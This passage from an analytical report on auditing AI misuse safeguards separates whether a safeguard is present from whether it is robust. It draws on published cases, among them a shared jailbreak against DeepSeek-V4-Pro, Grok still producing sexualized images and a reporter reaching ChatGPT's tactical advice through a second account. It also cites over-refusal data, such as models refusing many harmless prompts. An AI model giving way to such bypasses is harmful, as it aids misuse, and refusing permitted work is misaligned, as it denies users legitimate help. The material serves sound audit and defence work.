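That makes it a failure of maintenance as well as of robustness. Any safeguard may fail against a new attack, and a developer can reasonably say that it didn't foresee one. Failing against an attack known from last year or from the previous version is harder to excuse. An auditor can easily check for this by asking whether the developer keeps a record of known attacks and reruns them on each new model. Passing this check would prove little about new attacks, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have failed it.

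The same model had a negative resilience gap on the MLCommons benchmark, which averaged results over eleven attacks. Someone who wanted help from DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have used the jailbreak from social media.

### Retesting an announced restriction

Companies usually answer a public failure by announcing a fix, and sometimes outsiders check it. In January 2026, people on Elon Musk's social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted on 9 January that the limit didn't apply to the separate Grok app, where anyone could still generate images for free.

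On 14 January X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The measures applied to all users, including subscribers. The headline of Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) was broader than the company's sentence, which referred to Grok's account on X and didn't mention the chatbot outside X.

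Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with a series of prompts. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) found that the chatbot still produced such images even when the reporters warned it that the people shown did not consent. Reuters also reported that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing them in the same numbers. The restriction was thus at least partly effective where X had said it would apply, but an identical request could still succeed elsewhere, and only someone who tried both interfaces would have noticed the difference. The warnings made the requests worse, so this was again a failure of presence.

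A second check from the same month is less useful. Desmarais (2026) reported a think tank's finding that an overwhelming majority of the Grok content it analysed in mid-January depicted nudity or sexual activity. This does not show that the new measures failed, because they covered images of real people and Grok had a mode for adult content. A retest has to look for the specific content the company said it had stopped.

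X's announcement was specific enough to check. OpenAI's statements about better safeguards against violence were more general, which made a retest by Mother Jones (2026) harder to interpret. On 14 April a reporter simulated planning a mass shooting on a free ChatGPT account, without stating the intention outright. The safeguards took effect and held. The reporter then opened a second account, which took about a minute. On that account, ChatGPT gave extensive tactical advice over some 20 minutes before its responses became cautious again. An expert in threat assessment who read the exchange considered the test valid and the safeguards sporadic at best. OpenAI declined to answer the reporter's questions about the test. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

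### What tests of the live product can and can't establish

A test of the live product covers every layer at once, including those that laboratory tests leave out, of which account bans are the clearest example. If an attacker goes through six accounts before succeeding, and a free account takes a minute to open, the bans add about six minutes to the attack. The Mother Jones reporter found out by accident how quickly a new account opens. The company also treats a covert tester like any other user, because it doesn't know about the test.

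Some evidence about safeguards comes only from real cases. OpenAI confirmed that eight months before the attack at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in Canada, it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account because of extensive discussion of gun violence. It chose not to alert the police. Victims and their families allege in lawsuits that the shooter used ChatGPT to plan the attack and that OpenAI should have warned the authorities. An auditor counting bans would have recorded the safeguard as working, but no test can show whether this ban prevented anything, because that depends on the course of one person's life.

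Outsiders usually can't see what caused a failure. ChatGPT might have treated the reporter's two accounts differently because the wording differed, because the model's answers vary by chance, or because OpenAI was running different versions. The company's logs could narrow down the cause. Without them, even a reporter who can reproduce the failure doesn't know which layer caused it.

Published failures also do not show how often a safeguard fails. A journalist may have no story if the chatbot keeps refusing, so published tests probably overrepresent failures. The CCDH study does give a rate, but it applies to 18 scenarios that the researchers wrote, not to real teenagers' conversations.

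The tests are also difficult to repeat. GAO withheld its prompts for good reason, and the companies have since changed the products, so nobody outside GAO can check the original result or the claim that things have improved. GAO still has the prompts and a stopping rule, so it could rerun the improvised part with equally skilled investigators to find out whether the four products now last longer than 12 hours.

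## Whether audits should ask the two questions separately

After GAO's tests, OpenAI could cite hundreds of acceptable responses as evidence that its safeguards acted, while GAO could cite the plans its investigators still obtained as evidence that the safeguards were not robust. An audit that covered only one of these questions would have supported only one side. The argument for covering both has four premises.

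1. People who rely on an audit need to know whether a safeguard prevents harm when someone tries to cause it.
2. A safeguard can be present without being robust, and a system can be robust without a rule.
3. The two failures call for different remedies, and the two findings go out of date at different speeds.
4. A single score or tick hides which of the two failed.

### Testing the premises on cases

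A product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot first. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* points out that a regulator deciding whether a company may release a model mostly can't, because its tools either act after the harm or depend on evidence it demands in advance from companies with a reason to optimise for the test. Everyone a weapons safeguard is meant to stop is trying to cause harm, so results for people who aren't are weak evidence of whether it works. Deliberate misuse matters less for some other rules. A hospital wants its chatbot not to give patients dangerous advice about doses, and patients have little reason to trick it into doing so, so its responses to ordinary questions may be most of what the hospital needs to know.

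In a laboratory, it is easy to build a safeguard that is present but not robust. One safeguard in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* let through 3% of plain requests and 75% of adaptive attacks. Refusals and robustness don't always go together in real products either. In FAR.AI's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well on plain requests but not against jailbreaks, so an auditor who measures only the easier property may be wrong about the other. A model can also withhold dangerous knowledge without any safeguard, if it happens to lack that knowledge. The two properties are not fully independent, though. A capable model that answers plain requests can't be robust, so a bad enough result on presence is also evidence that robustness is missing.

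The remedies differ too. X could have dealt with Grok's behaviour in the separate app by extending a restriction that already worked on the Grok account, while DeepSeek had to strengthen refusals that were already in place. A finding of presence expires when the company changes the product, but a finding of robustness can expire even if the company changes nothing. For example, any earlier finding about DeepSeek-V3.2's robustness would have needed revising once a working jailbreak spread on social media, which would not have appeared in a log of configuration changes. Which finding expires sooner depends on the company, since one that adjusts its filters every week may invalidate a finding of presence before anyone discovers a new attack. The argument for separate questions is therefore safer if it relies on the different causes of expiry rather than on different speeds.

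*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) shows how a single result can hide which safeguard worked. It tested biology assistants in which a deployer adds its own controls to another company's model, and measured how well each arrangement separated hazardous requests from legitimate ones. Two arrangements using Claude Opus passed. When the researchers traced the results to their sources, the provider's own blocking accounted for 55.3 percentage points, and the two added controls contributed −4.3 and 0.0. A deployer who saw only the pass would have credited its own controls, and might have lost the protection by changing provider. This case concerns which safeguard was acting rather than whether any was robust, so the problem with single scores is broader than the mixing of presence and robustness.

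Splitting one number into two helps only if each has a clear meaning. *What Counts as Attack Success* (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models. Sixty-six reported attack success rates or a close equivalent, but 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) therefore advises auditors to look beyond the aggregate score and examine where the prompts came from, what evidence the judge required and which answers caused disagreement.

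### Whether only outcomes matter

If nobody gets help with a weapon, asking whether a rule was responsible can seem pedantic. The formula for R partly supports this objection. It already counts a plain request as an attack, so an auditor who knew R exactly would learn nothing more about the risk from that attacker by asking whether a safeguard was present.

A commenter under the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* makes a similar concession about a metal rod in a car. The car is exactly as safe with the same rod whether or not a safety standard for rods exists. But the commenter would think it foolish to use a rod that no standard covers, because the person fitting it doesn't know how strong it is and a standard is part of the reason to trust a rod. Auditors are in the same position because they never know R exactly, and incomplete testing makes it look higher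 than it is.

A good outcome in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. University of Oxford's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency found in 2015 that Volkswagen cars reduced their pollution only under laboratory conditions. On the road, they emitted 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Besides measuring emissions in the laboratory, regulators needed to know whether the emission controls were switched on during normal driving, which is a question about presence. An AI company could create the same problem without cheating if it ran a filter on the interface that auditors test but forgot to run it on another.

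A system can also get good results by refusing too much. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) considers a model that refuses 99% of harmless requests when they arrive in an altered form. The alteration has made the model nearly useless if it refuses only 10% of the same requests in plain form, but has changed little if it already refuses 95% of them. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models with higher safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests (rank correlation 0.836). Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% for safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless prompts.

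The objection is therefore not a reason to stop asking whether a safeguard is present. It is a good reason to ask about robustness as well, because a rule that doesn't change any outcome doesn't protect anyone.

### Where a plain request ends and an attack begins

The line between presence and robustness may seem arbitrary if a plain request counts as an attack in the formula. Karne, for example, used three versions of each of 647 harmful requests. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the requests (2%) in the version it refused most and 340 (53%) in the version it refused least, so an auditor could report either figure depending on the version used. A version worded to conceal its purpose arguably isn't a plain request, but people will disagree about where concealment begins.

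Measuring the two separately can be useful even when the line between plain requests and attacks is blurred. Reclassifying a few borderline requests would slightly change both rates in a paired test, but readers could still see how much the attack added. The three negative resilience gaps in Maple and colleagues' results also show that a plain request is not always the weakest attack.

The objection does limit how precise a presence finding can be. "The chatbot refuses 98% of plain requests" means little unless readers can find out how the auditor worded the requests, and two auditors who used different wording shouldn't compare their percentages. But combining the two questions would make things worse, because an audit would then record the same failure for a chatbot that gives weapons help to anyone who asks and one that gives it only after an expert has worked for seven hours.

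### Whether auditors should check only what they can verify

No audit can prove that a safeguard will withstand every attack. Restricting audits to documents, code and settings, which auditors can verify, would exclude robustness. It would also exclude the most informative level of presence, the rate at which a safeguard acts on plain requests, because that rate is also estimated from a sample.

Restricting auditors to verifiable facts would also leave judgements about robustness to the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 25% for proof that its deployment measures were sufficient. The framework listed possible ways to assess safeguards, including expert red-teaming and jailbreak benchmarks, but didn't commit OpenAI to any of them. An internal advisory group would decide whether the safeguards were sufficient. An auditor could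 confirm that the list existed and that the group had met, but couldn't assess whether its decision was right.

A better response is to make narrower claims. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) measures how long a red team takes to get past a system's safeguards. Constant account bans would interrupt the testers and make the results erratic, so the developer leaves their accounts open during the main evaluation. It tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score, using a separate evaluation to determine how much. The auditor can then report, for example, that a particular team with particular access needed 40 hours. Others can check that against the logs, and it doesn't imply that no faster attack exists.

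The objection is right about wording, since auditors shouldn't call a safeguard robust without naming the attacker and the budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes slow progress on worst-case robustness and fundamental limits to safeguarding open-weight models. A buyer choosing between imperfect systems will learn more from how much effort each one takes to break than from a verdict of "not robust".

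### Whether safety belongs to the model at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about misuse have no meaningful answer until someone specifies the context in which people use the model. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails, including legitimate marketing. Disinformation raises the same difficulty, because someone can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

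Misuse of this kind doesn't require a jailbreak, so a model could have a high R and still be useful to criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend placing most defences where attackers use a model's output, as email scanners do. They would assess how much risk releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already allow, a comparison that GAO's tests lacked. They also think red-teamers should stop asking whether a model can be misused, since "the answer is always yes", and should give early warning of new things attackers can do. They think third parties should lead this work, because a developer might find a danger it couldn't fix and then have to admit it was releasing the model anyway.

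They think refusal training and red-teaming have some use, and they make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They had also made an exception for non-consensual intimate images, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They add that a developer may still reasonably choose to refuse all nudity, because that would inconvenience legitimate users much less than refusing all emails would.

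Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Developers now work at several of these levels. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) covers practices that shape the model (filtering its training data and training it further afterwards), practices that control its deployment (monitoring and access control), and evaluations before release.

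Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against auditing a model's refusals alone. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position on alignment, as its title indicates. But the argument is weaker against an audit of the whole deployed system, where staff can see an account's history. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider misuse much easier to recognise from hundreds of queries than from one.

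Part of the objection still stands. An auditor can't tell a phishing email from a marketing email by reading it, so auditors can measure R only for harms that show up in the answers or in the account's behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that a high attack success rate is not evidence that harm has occurred. Auditors can measure how well a weapons safeguard withstands attacks, but for phishing they should state that most of the protection has to come from outside the AI system.

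### Publishing results without helping attackers

A published audit can show attackers which systems are weak and which methods work. MLCommons deals with this through controlled disclosure, publishing its benchmark results but withholding the materials that would let someone repeat the attacks.

| | Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each system's overall grade and resilience gap; results by hazard and by attack category, pooled across systems | Each system's results by hazard and by attack category |
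| Attacks | Broad categories | The specific attacks, altered prompts and code |
| Judge | Scoring rules and measured error rates | Component models, their instructions and decision thresholds |

Maple and colleagues give two reasons for withholding the attack materials. Releasing them would make misuse easier, particularly of open-weight models, which no one can fix centrally. Developers could also train on the published prompts and raise their scores without making their systems more robust.

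Because a published result can't be withdrawn, the team treated every decision as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm rather than the expected harm. It asked, among other things, whether missing information is what holds attackers back and whether the content has any lawful use. MLCommons doesn't expect ever to publish anything more detailed on indiscriminate weapons than results pooled across systems. Child-safety experts advised that results for individual systems would help the organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, so MLCommons plans to publish those results once it can give margins of error.

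This approach answers most of the objection. An overall grade may still help an attacker choose a target, but attackers can also find a weak chatbot by trying several, while most buyers have no comparable way to find a strong one. The larger drawback is that honest readers can't rerun the tests and have to trust whoever has seen the evidence. Maple and colleagues want independent reviewers to check the evidence so that nobody has to take a developer's word for it. So far they report only that one member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations.

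### Tests that cost too much or break the law

Few small developers could afford anything like OpenAI's automated attacks on Astra. They can start with plain requests, and if the system answers many of them, they don't need to pay a red team to learn that it isn't robust. Replaying known attacks is the next cheapest step and would have exposed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weakness. Shared tools such as the one in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), built around the EU's code of practice, may save developers some of the work of setting up tests.

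Adaptive testing can also require fairly little data. The method in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* sometimes reached a statistically valid conclusion after only 20 observations, though finding a rare jailbreak could take far more. A small company that builds on another developer's model can use that developer's test results for the model itself. It would still have to test its own product, because *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* argues that auditors should evaluate the route through which users reach the model.

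Cost therefore limits how thoroughly an auditor can answer the robustness question, but the report should include the question even when the auditor can't afford to test it. An entry of "not tested" is more useful to a buyer than a tick that doesn't specify what was tested.

More money would not let auditors directly test whether safeguards stop a model from generating child sexual abuse images. Deliberately generating such images is illegal in the United States, even for a safety test, as Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a paper on AI and child safety. The law rules out plain requests as well as jailbreaks. Developers report either testing stand-in concepts or avoiding such tests altogether. Law enforcement agencies may legally assess a model for this ability but can lack the budget or the expertise. Auditors can still check whether the developer screened its training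 data and whether its classifiers are running. Kale and colleagues call for secure evaluations by vetted institutions. Without them, an auditor may be able to confirm that safeguards exist but will have to leave their robustness unmeasured or rely on stand-ins.

### Safeguards that stop only casual misuse

Concentrating on determined attackers might undervalue a safeguard that stops everyone else. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that making attacks require more effort and resources leaves adversaries less likely to try and weakens the attacks they do make. It describes this approach as more realistic than searching for perfect solutions, since nobody can eliminate risk entirely.

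A weak safeguard can still stop casual users, which is a good reason to keep it and to ask about presence separately. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, someone who gave up after DeepSeek-V4-Pro's first refusal would have got nothing. If an audit had reported only the results under attack, the model would have looked no better than one without safeguards. But stopping casual users is not enough when one determined person could do enormous damage, and casual users can also get through once someone shares a jailbreak.

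## How an audit can report presence and robustness separately

If a safeguard stops casual users but fails against experts, an audit report should record each finding separately. Computer security evaluators have worked on this problem since the 1980s. Their schemes differ in how clearly they separate the two findings and in how much an evaluator can do just by reading documents.

### One ladder for features and assurance

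The US Department of Defense (1985) rated computer systems by a standard known as the Orange Book, which has two types of requirement. Feature requirements concern what a system does to control access to information, such as making users log in. Assurance requirements concern the evidence that those features are present and work as intended.

Both types share a single scale of grades, which runs from D, for systems that fail their evaluation, up through C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. *Computers at Risk* (1991), a review of computer security by a committee of the US National Research Council, reprints a summary of the grades. A C1 system prevents cooperating users from accidentally reading or destroying each other's data. C2 adds individual accountability through logins and audit records, and B1 adds labels for sensitive information. Resistance to intruders first appears in the summary at B2 ("relatively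 resistant to penetration") and B3 ("highly resistant"). A1 adds no features to B3 but requires developers to verify the design with formal methods.

A higher grade could therefore mean more features, better evidence that the features worked, or both. Only the step from B3 to A1 required better evidence without adding features. No grade described a system with few features but strong resistance to attack, so a buyer who wanted one could not specify it by grade.

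The single ladder still had advantages. The National Research Council notes that evaluators got faster because they saw many systems built to the same grade, and that vendors could design for a few clear targets. Buyers who knew little about security could ask for a sensible combination without working it out themselves.

However, the graded product often differed from what customers used. When the committee wrote, none of the rated computers had been evaluated with network software, although many would be on networks. Adding that software formally voided the evaluation. Some customers also asked for entire networks to be "B1", a grade meant for single products. The Department of Defense had warned that a product's grade was not approval for any particular use.

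The ladder became a paper exercise in which evaluators had to judge assurance indirectly. The committee imagined two identical products, one from staff with security clearances who worked in a secure facility and supplied many design documents, and one with none of this. The first would probably get a much higher assurance rating, although the second was no easier to attack. Evaluators relied on documents partly because nobody could test such complex systems exhaustively, and chatbots can't be tested exhaustively either. The committee recommended separating features and assurance somewhat more, and considered a European draft a reasonable example of this.

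### Correctness and strength in ITSEC

France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom developed that draft into the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991), or ITSEC. Under ITSEC, whoever requests an evaluation first writes a "security target", which lists the product's security functions, the threats they should counter and the ratings claimed for the product. Evaluators then assess the functions' correctness and effectiveness separately.

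Correctness means the developer implemented the functions properly. The levels run from E0 (inadequate confidence) to E6. At E1 the evaluators need an informal description of the architecture and tests showing that the product meets its security target. At E3 they also examine source code or hardware drawings, and at E6 they need formal specifications. A higher level requires more rigorous evidence about how the developer built the product, but it doesn't by itself require resistance to a stronger attacker.

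Effectiveness means that the functions counter the stated threats. Evaluators check whether the functions support each other and whether known weaknesses matter in practice. They also check whether an administrator could set up the product insecurely while reasonably believing it to be secure. In an AI product, they might find a filter that customers wrongly think covers every interface. Evaluators also rate how well each critical mechanism withstands direct attack.

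| Strength | What the mechanism protects against |
|---|---|
| Basic | Random accidents, though knowledgeable attackers may defeat it |
| Medium | Attackers with limited opportunities or resources |
| High | All but attackers with a high level of expertise, opportunity and resources |

A chatbot's filter could get a high correctness level and only a basic strength rating if it runs exactly as designed but anyone with a shared jailbreak can get past it. ITSEC describes a requirement for high confidence in correctness but low strength as unlikely, though AI developers can end up with that combination without wanting it.

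ITSEC comes much closer to separate findings on presence and robustness than the Orange Book did, but its evaluations could still rely heavily on documents. Above E1, evaluators mainly check the tests and analyses that the sponsor supplies. A product fails on effectiveness only if the evaluation uncovers an exploitable weakness that remains when the evaluation ends. A product can therefore pass because its evaluators were poor at finding weaknesses, or because the developer patched the only one they found. ITSEC limits this problem by requiring evaluators to analyse vulnerabilities independently and run penetration tests, but the rating doesn't include the hours they spent or the number of attacks they tried.

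Evaluators also have to assume that staff will follow the operating procedures, since there is usually no evidence from actual use. An AI company with a good written procedure for reviewing suspicious accounts would benefit from this assumption even if its reviewers were a month behind.

### Naming the attacker in the Common Criteria

According to the *Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings*, two US agencies announced at a 1993 workshop that they would work with Canada and the Europeans to align their criteria. This work led to the Common Criteria, which governments still use to certify products such as smart cards and network equipment.

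The Common Criteria evaluation method (2022) separates functional tests from vulnerability assessment. In the functional tests, evaluators check that the developer tested the product's security functions and that the functions behave as described. In the vulnerability assessment, they act as an attacker with a stated "attack potential", look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. At the lowest levels they only search public information for known weaknesses before testing, while at higher levels they analyse the design systematically. An ISO/IEC technical report (2022) on the latest revision draws a related distinction between specification-based and attack-based evaluation.

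Evaluators calculate the attack potential an attack requires by adding points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it takes. The table below comes from *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), a specification by the European standards body ETSI.

| Points an attack requires | The product resists attackers rated | Vulnerability test level | EU rating |
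|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | None | None | Basic |
| 10 to 13 | Basic | 1 and 2 | Substantial |
| 14 to 19 | Enhanced-basic | 3 | High |
| 20 to 24 | Moderate | 4 | High |
| More than 24 | High | 5 | High |

The easiest attack determines the result, as it does for R. If one attack on a product requires 22 points and another requires 12, the product resists only basic attackers.

Every test level comes with a stated attacker, which is a major improvement over the earlier schemes, but summaries can still omit this information. The EU's "high" rating covers three levels of resistance, the lowest of which covers only enhanced-basic attackers, so a buyer should also ask for the test level.

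A good result also doesn't cover stronger attacks. FMV, the Swedish agency that runs the country's certification body, explains that an evaluation at level 2 doesn't consider attacks that need moderate potential or more. Evaluators at that level have to report only the remaining weaknesses that an enhanced-basic attacker could exploit, so a report that lists no weaknesses beyond those isn't evidence that none exist.

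ETSI warns that a product initially expected to resist attackers with high attack potential may later resist only those with basic potential, because people refine attacks and share them. A jailbreak would likewise score almost no points for attack potential once someone had shared it.

Parts of a Common Criteria evaluation can still be just paperwork. For example, a simple cross-table may be enough to show that the developer's tests cover each part of the design. The table helps find parts that nobody tested, but completing it involves no attack. The search of public sources for known vulnerabilities, used at the lowest assurance levels, suits products that people have already studied. When a chatbot launches, nobody has published a jailbreak for it, though one for the previous version might work unchanged, as happened with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

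### Audits that follow a control over time

Auditors of financial controls also assess design and operation separately. Suppose a company requires two managers to approve every large payment. To assess the control's design, the auditor first considers whether it would prevent or detect errors if the managers followed it. The auditor then assesses its operation by sampling large payments from the year and checking whether two managers approved each one.

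SOC 2 reports apply the same distinction to service companies such as cloud providers. An accounting firm examines a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, related matters such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six to twelve months.

AI auditors could borrow the approach of the Type 2 report. An auditor who sees a filter running on Tuesday doesn't know whether it ran the week before. Checking logs from randomly chosen days over several months would give much better evidence that the filter stays on.

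But the distinction between design and operation does not account for an attacker. Suppose a SOC 2 auditor checks 25 employees who left the company and finds that staff closed every account on time. By the formula for a clean run, staff could still be failing to close accounts on time in up to 11% of ordinary departures. The sample also provides almost no evidence about whether staff would catch a second account that a departing employee had secretly set up.

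Financial auditors consider fraud, and a company may include regular penetration tests among its SOC 2 controls. The SOC 2 auditor would then check that the company ran the tests and followed up on the results, but would not attack the system. The audit is most likely to mislead a customer who reads that a control "operated effectively" and concludes that it would stop an intruder.

### What the proposals for AI safeguards record

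In *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute recommends that developers evaluate safeguards in five steps, and it provides a template for reporting the results. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent, preferably naming the attackers. It then lists the safeguards it plans to use. Some stop users from getting harmful help from the AI system, others keep dangerous people from accessing it, and the rest keep these measures working over time.

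These two steps record a safeguard's presence mostly as the company has documented it, so an auditor would still have to check the live product.

In the third step, the developer collects evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can include results on existing datasets, automated attacks and red-teaming, and the institute wants outside parties to gather or assess some of it. The evidence can concern both presence and robustness, and a developer could fill most of this part of the report with fixed tests. An auditor can prevent confusion by listing results on presence and results on robustness under separate headings. In the fourth step, the developer plans regular reassessments, partly because new jailbreaks appear. In the fifth, the developer decides whether all this is enough and writes a justification. The institute would like outsiders to review the justification and the developer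 to publish it, with redactions if necessary.

### From red-teaming to an estimate of risk

The five steps don't determine how much robustness is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes one way to decide. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. The developer starts with a broad claim and breaks it into smaller, testable claims. In this example, the broad claim is that an AI model with safeguards doesn't raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a chosen threshold.

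The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains how the argument works. Red teams estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, testing components separately where testing them all together is impractical. The developer enters this result into an "uplift model", together with estimates of what the AI model can do and who might misuse it. The uplift model then estimates how much misuse the safeguards would prevent.

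A simplified example with invented numbers shows why effort matters. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to misuse a chatbot. If getting past its safeguards takes 40 hours and 2% of these people would work that long, 20 succeed. If someone publishes a jailbreak that reduces the work to one hour, and 60% would work that long, 600 succeed. The risk is then 30 times as high, even though the company hasn't changed anything.

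The developer in the safety case therefore keeps measuring risk after release, for instance through repeated evaluations or a bounty programme for jailbreaks. It must also act before the risk crosses the threshold, because changing a deployment takes time. The paper allows one month, an arbitrary stand-in for a developer's own cautious estimate.

A safety case of this kind is mainly about robustness. Presence is a precondition, because the red team's result applies to the product only if the product runs the safeguards that the red team attacked. An auditor should record that check separately, since even a sophisticated uplift model can't compensate for a filter that is switched off. The final risk estimate also depends on guesses about how many people would try and how long they would persist. An auditor can verify the red team's hours much more easily than those guesses, so a report should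 give the hours even if it also gives the estimate. The AI Security Institute presents this as only one possible way to make the case.

### Shared benchmarks and audit requirements

The first two of GovAI's seven recommendations for biological safeguards come closest to separating presence from robustness. Developers would report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and how often the safeguards wrongly block harmless prompts. They would also report in a standard way how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards.

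The third recommendation, a report for each major deployment, is about presence. Under the fourth and fifth, developers would specify how requirements tighten as a model becomes more useful for causing biological harm, and how they reassess safeguards when new findings emerge. The last two concern access for vetted researchers, with extra oversight if the developer relaxes restrictions for them. An access programme of this kind is another deployed configuration for an auditor to check.

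GovAI acknowledges that today's evaluations mostly cover the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It also outlines composite "safeguard levels" for judging whether a deployment is adequate against different attackers. Buyers would find these levels convenient, as they did the Orange Book's grades. But the levels could also hide the same information those grades did, unless each level came with the separate results behind it.

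The October 2026 requirements from Owotogbe and colleagues cover robustness audits of all kinds of AI systems. The researchers derived 43 requirements from 74 studies and added one after a survey of practitioners. Several correspond to fields that a report on safeguards needs:

- The audit's scope should state the claim, the boundary of the system, the kinds of disturbance considered and any exclusions.
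- Auditors should probe the model with defined stresses, including adversarial examples, and use additional methods where one is insufficient.
- They should reassess the system when the data, users, attacks, model or deployment conditions change.
- The final report should include the evidence, its limitations and the remaining risks.

After the survey, the researchers added the requirement that auditors identify the external models, software and services a system depends on, and state how limited access to them restricts the audit's conclusion. This would help anyone auditing a product that a small company builds on another developer's model.

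Robustness here includes coping with noise, blurred images and changes in ordinary data as well as resisting attackers, so an audit could satisfy many of the requirements without a hostile tester. It could even meet the requirement to probe the model without using attackers who adapt. Auditors also don't have to confirm separately that a named safeguard is running in the deployed product, although setting the system's boundary and checking its mitigations would partly cover this.

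Practitioners mostly agreed with the list, with 81% of 5,504 ratings from 128 people expressing agreement. However, only 143 of the 1,720 people the researchers invited responded, and those interested in robustness audits may have been more likely to do so. It is also easy to agree that an audit should document its limitations, and nobody has yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits.

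| Proposal | Where it records presence | Where it records robustness | What an auditor should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute's five steps | Requirements, list of safeguards, results on existing datasets | Named attackers, red-teaming, reassessment plan | A check of the live product |
| *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* | As a precondition of the argument | Red-team effort, uplift model, monitoring after release | Proof that the product runs the safeguards tested |
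| GovAI's recommendations | Shared benchmarks, wrongly blocked prompts, a report for each deployment | Ease of bypass, the model's performance afterwards | Tests of access controls and monitoring |
| Owotogbe and colleagues' requirements | System boundary, mitigations, outside components | Stress tests, triggers for reassessment, remaining risks | An adaptive attacker with a stated budget |

### A report entry for one rule

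An auditor can combine the useful parts of these schemes in one entry per rule. The example below is for an invented chatbot with a rule against helping people build weapons. The company offers the chatbot in its own app, through an interface for businesses and on partner websites. All the numbers are also invented, and ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

**Presence**

| Field | Entry | Sentence it permits | Sentence it does not permit |
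|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The usage policy of 4 August 2026 bans help with building weapons | "The company has a written rule." | "The chatbot refuses weapons requests." |
| Mechanism | Refusal training, an output filter and account suspension | "The company built three safeguards for this rule." | "All three protect every user." |
| Deployed configurations | App: all three, with the filter running on all 30 days sampled from August to October. Business interface: no filter. Partner websites: not checked | "The filter ran in the app on every day sampled." | "The filter covers everyone who uses the chatbot." |
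| Plain-request result | App: withheld help on 392 of 400 requests, or 98% (96% to 99%). Business interface: 376 of 400, or 94% (91% to 96%) | "The app withheld help on 98% of these plain requests." | "The app stops 98% of attackers." |
| Over-refusal | The app refused 18 of 300 harmless chemistry questions, or 6% (4% to 9%) | "The app refused 6% of these harmless questions." | "Chemists won't notice the safeguards." |

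The robustness part covers only the app, so the auditor should write "not tested" for the business interface and the partner websites. The auditor can't apply the app's results to the business interface, because it lacks one of the safeguards that the testers had to get past in the app.

**Robustness of the app**

| Field | Entry | Sentence it permits | Sentence it does not permit |
|---|---|---|---|
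| Threat model | An amateur who wants usable instructions and knows published jailbreaks but can't retrain the model | "This result is about determined amateurs." | "The safeguards withstand experts." |
| Access | A paid account that shows only the chatbot's answers, with account suspension off | "Testers attacked the refusal training and the filter." | "Testers attacked everything a real user would face." |
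| Budget | 60 testers, with one request and up to four hours each | "No tester had more than four hours." | "The safeguards withstand a week of work." |
| Whether attackers adapted | Yes, after each reply, but they couldn't share methods | "Testers changed approach when the chatbot refused." | "Testers tried every kind of attack." |
| Successes and attempts | 9 of 60 testers succeeded, or 15% (8% to 26%). The most promising method then worked in 14 of 20 new trials, or 70% (48% to 85%) | "One method worked in 14 of 20 new trials." | "The app is 85% robust." |
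| Effort to first failure | The fastest successful tester needed 50 minutes | "One amateur got through in 50 minutes." | "The safeguards hold for 50 minutes." |
| Test date and retest trigger | 9 to 20 November 2026. Retest after a change to the model or safeguards, after a working jailbreak becomes public, or by 20 February 2027 | "This was the result in November 2026." | "The app is still this robust." |

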